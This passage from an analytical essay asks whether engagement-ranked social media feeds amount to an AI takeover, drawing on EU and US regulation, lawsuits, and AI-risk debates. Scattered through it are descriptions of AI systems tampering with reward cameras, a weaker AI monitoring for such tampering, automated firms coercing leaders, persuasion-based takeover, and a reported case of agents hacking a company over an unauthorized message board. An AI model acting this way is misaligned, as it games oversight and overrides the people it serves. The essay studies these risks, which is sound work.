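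Surveys have other problems even if a company is willing to pay for them. People who answer them may differ from people who don't. Respondents may also answer as the person they would like to be, asking for documentaries that they then don't watch. And what someone wants to see can still be bad for other people. When Milli and colleagues simulated a feed based on what users said they wanted, it dropped posts from readers' political opponents. A platform could reduce this last problem by combining the two remedies and counting a post as worthwhile only if users on both political sides say it is.

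### The law in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess, at least once a year, the *systemic risks* that their design creates, including the design of their recommender systems. The listed risks include harm to elections and public debate, to minors, and to physical and mental well-being. Platforms must take reasonable measures to reduce the risks they find, though the DSA doesn't prescribe a metric, and they must pay for an independent audit. They must also explain the main criteria their recommenders use and offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

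A non-profiled feed helps only people who choose it, and the personalized one usually remains the default. It may also come too late for long-term users. On X, turning the algorithm off didn't reverse the changes in opinion that turning it on had caused. The Digital Services Act's duty to reduce risks goes further, because it lets the European Commission, which enforces the act against the largest platforms, demand a different design.

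In February 2026 the Commission used this power against what it called addictive design, issuing a preliminary finding that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay and personalized recommendations put users into "autopilot mode". Computer Weekly's *European Commission* reports that the Commission wanted TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false". In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding against Facebook and Instagram. According to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of risking mental health with addictive designs*, it wants Meta to make its recommendations less focused on engagement. Meta disputes the allegations.

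The finding most directly about metrics came on 6 November 2026. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which people who watch videos about sadness, isolation or body image get more and more of them. dawn.fi's *EU* (2026), a Finnish report, adds that the Commission found users can press "Not interested" and still get the same material, because time spent watching counts for more. The Commission thinks TikTok should stop using watch time to steer recommendations and rely more on what users explicitly choose. If it imposes that change, a regulator will have ordered a platform to give up its main proxy.

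None of the European Commission's addictive-design cases under the Digital Services Act has led to a fine yet. The Commission opened its case against TikTok in February 2024, and TikTok can still reply to the preliminary findings. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, a German report from early December 2026, counts 20 preliminary findings under the act so far but fines against only three companies, X (€120 million) and the online shops Temu (€200 million) and AliExpress (€550 million). Critics find the Commission timid. The Commission says its decisions have to survive in court and that its aim is better services, not penalties.

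The threat of a fine can be enough to make a company promise changes. At the end of November, thirteen months after a preliminary finding on the subject, Meta promised to let users report illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. The largest possible fine was more than €12 billion, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*. But a shorter complaint form reduces engagement very little, so the promise is weak evidence that Meta would change its feed under similar pressure.

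In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, Dittmer (2026) argues that lasting reform needs binding design rules rather than quick fixes. On 11 November the European Commission proposed such rules in a Digital Fairness Act, which would let every user switch off infinite scroll and autoplay. Several members of the European Parliament objected that both features would stay on until users found the setting. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* reports that the Social Democrats want non-personalized recommendations to be the default. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) stresses that the proposal isn't law and that neither Parliament nor the member states have taken a position on it.

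### American courts and states

In the United States, the pressure has come mostly from lawsuits about children and teenagers. Federal law largely protects platforms from liability for what users post, so the plaintiffs sue over product design instead. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who had used YouTube since she was six and Instagram since she was nine. The vote was ten to two, and Meta's share of the damages was 70%, or $4.2 million, according to the Swedish report *EU vill minska mobilberoendet* (Dagens PS). Meta took in that much about every 11 minutes in 2025. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026).

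The number of cases matters more than the size of that award. The Straits Times' *Why social media giants are on trial in the US* counted more than 3,000 similar claims by young people and their families against Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap, along with more than 1,300 complaints by school districts. The four companies paid $27 million to settle with a single rural district in Kentucky. New Mexico won judgments totalling $942 million against Meta after a jury found that it had misled young people about safety. (A New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay another $25 billion in October, but that case concerned data privacy and hate speech.)

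The August settlement between Meta and the states is the largest result so far on harm to minors. De Andres and Alacaci (2026), in *Meta agrees to pay up to $18B to settle social media addiction case with US states*, put the total at about $18 billion, of which $5.3 billion depends on similar measures and payments by TikTok and YouTube. The deal still needed a judge's approval when Meta announced it. Over ten years, even the full sum would cost Meta less than 1% of its 2025 revenue a year, so the required changes may matter more. Besides the two-hour limit, Meta must block teenagers' access from midnight to 6 a.m. unless a parent lifts the restriction, hide like counts on their posts, and offer them a feed that isn't personalized. An independent auditor will have wide access to the company's information and can report to the states' attorneys general.

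A second Los Angeles trial began in October with two more young plaintiffs. Meta settled with one just before the trial started and with the other after jury selection had begun. TikTok and YouTube had already settled, leaving only Snap expected to face the jury, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). Settlements compensate the plaintiffs, but juries then decide fewer cases about whether a feed's design was at fault. The companies deny that they designed their platforms to addict young people.

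In 2024 New York and California also passed laws against giving minors "addictive feeds" without a parent's consent. These are roughly feeds that select posts using data about the user. NetChoice, an industry group, challenged California's law, and a federal appeals court let most of it stand in September 2025. That same month, New York's attorney general proposed detailed rules for the state's law.

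These laws and lawsuits are the kind of public reaction that Jedlička expects to slow any slide into powerlessness, and they have already led Meta to agree to design changes. But that agreement came eight years after Facebook's surveys found that many users thought their feeds had got worse, and the laws and lawsuits mainly protect minors. The lawsuits also depend on plaintiffs with an injury of their own, such as an eating disorder, and an adult who thinks that engagement ranking has made politics angrier has no comparable injury to show a jury.

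## Does it count as a takeover?

The laws and lawsuits show that people can still change how feeds work, though slowly. In Christiano's scenario, they eventually lose that ability permanently. Whether this counts as a takeover depends partly on whether society then drifts for centuries with nobody in charge or machines soon take control. Christiano argued about this with Carl Shulman, another AI risk researcher, in the comments under *What failure looks like*.

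### How long could nobody be in charge?

Shulman complained that the post led readers to imagine a future without robot armies. A writer at Vox, for instance, had taken Part I to be about people becoming irrelevant, not extinct. Shulman thought that AI systems with badly chosen goals would eventually control the armed forces, or build their own, and then take humanity's resources, and that by then people couldn't win even if they were united.

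Christiano agreed about Part II, in which some systems seek influence. In Part I, where the only problem is specifying goals, he thought engineers could probably build systems that avoid killing people. For example, they might train a system to take actions that it predicts will lead to videos people rate as acceptable. The videos would still look fine after society had gone off course, because what had gone wrong would be too complicated for people to understand.

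Shulman brought up Christiano's own objection that a system rewarded for good videos can tamper with the camera. Christiano answered that most ways of doing this would pass through stages at which a weaker AI could spot the tampering and penalize it. He expected this safeguard to fail eventually, but quite late.

Christiano gave way on timing, though, and agreed that a robot takeover would follow Part I, perhaps after something like a year. He expected AI capable of catastrophe to arrive only shortly before the "singularity", a period of extremely rapid technological change, so a society that couldn't steer would soon be in much deeper trouble. "In that sense Part I is misleading," he wrote. He doubted that anyone would care what happened in 2048 if there is a Dyson sphere (a vast structure that collects a star's energy) in 2050. He focused on the earlier period because it was the last in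 which people could have changed the outcome.

Shulman doubted that the stage could last. If people had fairly well-aligned AI, he expected them to use it immediately to build better-aligned AI and to undo harms such as Facebook maximizing clicks. If they had lost the power to undo such harms, he expected the loss to continue until they controlled almost nothing. He could imagine one mixed outcome, with each country at one extreme or the other. In it, AI systems have taken over the United States and China, including their robot armies, but Japan's robot army still obeys people.

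Shulman called the middle state "unstable", which is a claim about how quickly a society leaves it. Suppose a society in the middle state has a 30% chance each year of recovering and a 30% chance of losing control completely. The chance that it is still in the middle state after five years is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If each chance is only 2% a year, the chance that it is still there after five years is 0.96⁵, or about 82%, and the middle state lasts 25 years on average.

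Both of Shulman's exits depend on very capable AI. Feed rankers can't design better-aligned successors or raise an army. In a world with only narrow systems, the yearly chances of an exit would depend on courts, elections and companies, and could be low. The instability argument is therefore much stronger for Christiano's world, where AI runs most of the economy, than for one with only narrow systems.

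Other commenters disputed each half of it. One pointed out that partly aligned systems might aim at the wrong thing when asked to solve alignment, unless people can check their answers. Rohin Shah was more hopeful and expected people to solve even Part I by default. He thought the scenario assumed that human reasoning would not improve, even though AI could help improve it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, thought the decline had started before machine learning and that existing systems had made it much worse. He thought civilization had little ability left to achieve anything that can't be measured quickly. If he is right, the middle state has already lasted for years. But the US states that sued Meta have since obtained design changes whose benefits to children will take years to measure, which counts against such a bleak view.

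### How much of the production web needs a general agent?

Critch's production web is the most detailed story in which people lose control and no single agent is to blame. His management software can plan from the start, so he never claimed that narrow systems would be enough to cause this, but the story still helps show where they would fall short. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) revises the story, and the steps below combine the two versions.

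| Step in the story | What it requires | Could narrow systems do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Software recommends more profitable decisions | Prediction, plus planning for unusual choices | Partly; software already recommends rents |
| Software directs staff and settles disputes | Conversation, and new plans when people object | Only routine parts, such as shift rosters |
| Companies negotiate deals with each other | Planning, and a sense of what the other side wants | Only standard trades, as on a stock exchange |
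| Software improves the management software | Programming, and deciding what to build next | Only by testing variants of an existing design |
| Robots make almost anything | Robotics, and a plan for each new product | Only on production lines that people have set up |
| Regulators fall behind | Speed and complexity | Yes |
| People can't shut the facilities down | Active defence, or deep human dependence | Through dependence, but not through active defence |
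| Farmland, water and oxygen run low | Production on a huge scale | Yes, if production continued |

Narrow systems could therefore advise managers at the beginning of the story and use up resources at the end. In the middle, somebody has to negotiate, design products and decide what to build. If no AI can do that, the companies still need human managers and engineers.

Critch's fast version depends on general agents even more. By the 90th day, many of its automated organizations can model human institutions well enough to infer private information. They run anonymous news sites and leak true stories that make companies more willing to deal with them. They give homeowners cars and yachts to discourage them from supporting regulation. When the organizations broker a deal to abolish nuclear weapons, lethal drones are sent to some of the leaders to pressure them to comply. Most people would call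 this a takeover, even though several organizations carry it out.

Narrow systems could contribute most by making people depend on them. In one version of the story, governments could shut the companies down only by fighting a civil war against them and the people who depend on them. Critch and Russell compare this to ants that feed on acacia trees until they can't digest anything else, and then protect the trees. The comparison suits narrow systems well because an acacia has no plans. They also mention the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very difficult to shut down or even regulate. That example fits less well, because oil companies employ many people who plan.

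A production web of narrow systems would probably resemble that industry. It could do a lot of damage and be very hard to shut down, but people would be running it.

### What the definitions cover

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets a demanding standard for the kind of AI that could take over. The AI it describes outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. It also makes and carries out plans based on a model of the world, and that model represents fairly accurately what would follow from gaining power over people.

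His argument has six steps:

1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable.
2. People have strong incentives to build them.
3. Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power, with damage of more than $1 trillion.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered.
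6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe.

In April 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of all six steps happening by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later raised it to more than 10%. The power-seeking in the fifth step can come from many systems combined, so a takeover in his sense doesn't require a single machine.

A feed ranker may beat any human at predicting clicks, but it has no plans and no model of what it could gain from power. Carlsmith distinguishes damage by an agent that works against the people trying to repair it from passive damage such as nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't actively resist cleanup. A harmful ranking formula is passive in the same way. The company that profits from it may well use lawyers and lobbyists to resist repairs, but that wouldn't make the case an AI takeover, because Carlsmith counts companies and nations as human agents, however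 much harm they do.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines "loss of control" as scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The commonly discussed scenarios require an AI to have, and use, abilities that can undermine human control. The 2026 edition, quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), instead requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". Both definitions exclude an ordinary feed ranker because it isn't a general-purpose system.

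The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes the risk as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", according to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). By this standard, X controls its ranker, since it changed the reply weight, and OpenAI controlled its flattering chatbot, since it withdrew the update. But the definition covers control of a machine, and a society could be able to shut down every machine and still never agree to shut any of them down.

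*Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes the international report's definition alongside one from the Institute for Security and Technology, which also covers the inability to return a system to an earlier safe state. Even if a system is restored, its users may stay changed, as the X experiment suggests.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, start from people instead of machines. For them, people are in control if they can set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This takes four things:

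- the ability to set goals and change them
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening
- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way
- parts of the system whose goals fit together well enough

After 2018 Facebook could sense the harm from its new formula, but it was slow to intervene.

On this account, people can lose control even if no AI gains any. They can also lose it at one level and keep it at another. A student who would pay for everyone to leave TikTok, but can't bear to leave by herself, has lost some control over her evenings, even though her country hasn't lost control of its future. Chin and colleagues conclude that AI far below superintelligence can cause losses of this kind, and that such losses have long been possible. Their definition suits feeds much better than the others do, but it also covers many ordinary failures, such as a family's failure to keep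 to its budget.

Critch and Russell classify risks by who is accountable. If no single group is mainly responsible for the technology, they call the harm "diffusion of responsibility", a type that includes the production web. If one group is mainly responsible, they classify the harm by what the technology's creators expected and intended. This gives five more types: harms that are bigger than expected, worse than expected, knowingly tolerated, deliberately caused by criminals, or deliberately caused by states.

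Two of their invented cases closely resemble the problems with feeds. In one, an email assistant learns that users accept its suggestions more often when it makes them nervous about other people, and over several years much of the population becomes distrustful, which its makers didn't expect. In the other, a company's automated A/B tests show that it gains users by getting them to create problems for each other that only its tools can solve. Employees object, but outside auditors can't make sense of the testing system and find no fault, so the company carries on.

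Facebook's 2018 change arguably moved from one of these types to the other once its researchers described the harm. Takeover isn't one of the six types, because Critch and Russell sort harms by the people behind the technology, not by who holds power at the end. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that Critch and Russell also don't explicitly consider the death of all humans or count how many people help cause a catastrophe.

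### Four tests

It helps to ask four separate questions about each case. In the table, "the result" means people's loss of control rather than their deaths, because even an AI that seeks power might kill people only as a side effect.

| Case | Do people lose the ability to steer? | Does anything else hold control? | Is the result aimed at? | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's feeds | No, though they steer slowly | No; companies run the feeds, within some legal limits | No; companies aim at engagement and revenue | Mostly, but some effects may last |
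| Christiano's end state | Yes | Not at first; machines do later | Not at first; each system pursues its own metric | No, on his account |
| Production web | Yes, by the end | Yes; automated companies do, without a common leader | No, though the companies defend their facilities | Only at enormous cost, if at all |
| Takeover by a general agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not, since the agent would resist |

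Today's feeds don't pass the first test, because people can still change them. The delays come from revenue, competition and slow courts. For now, the harm from feeds is best described as a failure of institutions, and it is partly structural where a company that reformed alone would lose out to rivals. Tobias Baumann, another commenter on Christiano's post, thought the problems in the post were generally institutional failures too. He wrote that humans and organizations have always pursued what is easy to measure, and that advanced AI could make this better or worse. Christiano replied that he was describing what was most likely to go wrong, not a necessary feature of AI.

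Christiano's end state is the only row in the table where people lose control and nothing else has it. Given his concession to Shulman, this may remain true for only about a year.

The production web is harder to classify, because no company in it sets out to rule anyone and the companies have no shared plan. But by the end people can't stop them, so they hold decisive power over humanity and have carried out a takeover. In the 2023 version, the companies pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and social status, which are easier to gain with power. The software learned these aims by imitating human business leaders.

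One objection is that separate systems can't hold power together. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised a similar doubt about Part II of Christiano's post. He argued that the most influential systems also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police one another. He added that every world leader could in theory launch a coup at the same moment, but that this doesn't make it likely. Wei Dai, another commenter, replied with the example of China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders seized power without strong coordination. Their rivalry didn't return power to the people they ruled, and rivalry between automated companies might not either.

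Whether people can undo the result depends partly on how much harm they would suffer in doing so. Critch and Russell cite the 2010 flash crash as a case in which people reversed the damage. Their production web scenario ends, at best, with people shutting the web down and then enduring decades of economic dislocation, deprivation and possibly famine, and at worst with people fighting a war with the companies or dying before they can organize a defence. Even the best ending would be "extremely costly", so it would count as loss of control under the 2026 international definition.

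Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, could imagine an AI taking over mainly by persuasion, with people eventually agreeing to their own deaths, possibly without understanding what they had agreed to. This case would be easy to misclassify because its early stages might look much like the preference shifts that feeds may cause. The difference would show when people pushed back. A general agent seeking power could change its argument or discredit its critics, whereas a ranker would keep sorting posts by score until somebody changed the formula.

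General agents now exist. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. The agents coordinated the attack on an unauthorized shared message board. The incident was far from a takeover of humanity, but it was a different kind of failure from that of a ranker that gives replies too much weight.

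### Living well without a say

None of the four tests is about whether people are worse off. The LessWrong commenter who read Christiano's Part I as describing a world where people live well but have little influence still thought that world would lose more than 99% of all the good the future could hold.

Humans could become richer while losing influence. Suppose the economy grows a thousandfold while the share that humans control falls from 100% to 1%. Humans are then ten times richer, but AI systems direct the other 99% of the world's resources. Christiano thinks people care about their share of influence over the future as well as their short-term wealth, so he would count this as a serious loss.

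Someone who cares mainly about the people alive today may not be moved by this. Carlsmith doesn't assume that humans should always keep power either. He wants to avoid disempowerment that AI systems *impose* on people who have lost control of them. If citizens understood what they were giving up and freely chose to hand decisions to machines, his objection wouldn't apply in the same way. Chin and colleagues also mention a more sceptical argument, that people can't lose control because they never had it. Nobody chose the industrial economy as a whole, and most individuals have almost no say in where their society is going. But societies have banned dangerous chemicals and made cars safer, and a society could lose the ability to do such things.

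Influence is also valuable for reasons that don't depend on the distant future. People without it may live comfortably, but they are safe only as long as the arrangement suits whoever or whatever has it. If the machines' metrics drifted again and life got worse, people would have no way to correct them.

A present-day feed can make people angrier or waste their evenings without reducing their ability to regulate it. So neither harm nor contentment is enough by itself to show whether people have lost control.

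### What the label changes

The label can have legal consequences. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports that the EU's code of practice lists loss of control as a systemic risk that companies must assess and reduce. California's Senate Bill 53 includes it among the critical safety incidents that developers of the most advanced AI must identify, respond to and report. The *Playbook* found no clear, common definition of the term that people could act on. An ordinary feed ranker falls outside the EU code because it isn't a general-purpose model, but the EU already regulates feeds under the Digital Services Act, so calling their harms a "loss of control" would add little to regulators' powers.

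A broad label could also make it harder to set priorities. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* said that the term covers a "very wide spectrum" of events, and a chatbot that gets around one of its guardrails technically counts. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* limits the term to cases with catastrophic or existential risk, because those cases call for a different response. Emergency planners need a narrow definition like this, but people who study slow social change may need a broader one, because most of what they want to study would happen before regaining control became extremely costly.

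Takeover and gradual loss of control differ more in their remedies than in their legal categories. Chin's 2025 paper treats a takeover as a sudden loss of control to a single highly competent AI, and compares it to Chile's military coup of 1973. It compares gradual loss of control to the flash crash, which took minutes but followed years of traders adopting automated systems. Chin would counter a takeover mainly before anyone builds the dangerous system, for instance by halting development as AI approaches dangerous levels of automated research. Acting that early is much harder against gradual loss, because people want the useful AI that causes it. Most of the effort therefore has to come later, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can still meet their needs.

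The two kinds of remedy can also apply to the same event. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch imagines two countries that each build a system to detect attacks and retaliate with total destruction. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. Engineers could have prevented the war by making the detector more reliable, or diplomats could have persuaded the countries not to rely on threats of annihilation. It is correct to call the war either an accident or structural, though the first description draws attention to the detector and the second to the threats.

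Critch and Russell propose institutions that would regularly assess whether humanity can still shut down or redirect, as a whole, the many algorithms an economy depends on. These assessments would be useful whether the danger was a takeover or a drift. They would also be difficult because, although a regulator can test whether one company can switch off one system, nobody can safely test whether a country could do without all of them at once.

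The choice of label also affects who gets the blame. Calling the harms of feeds a takeover by algorithms makes it easier to overlook the executives who chose the metrics and turned down repairs. That would be a mistake while those executives can still change the formula. In the production web, blaming the board members would eventually stop being useful, because they would no longer be able to change anything.
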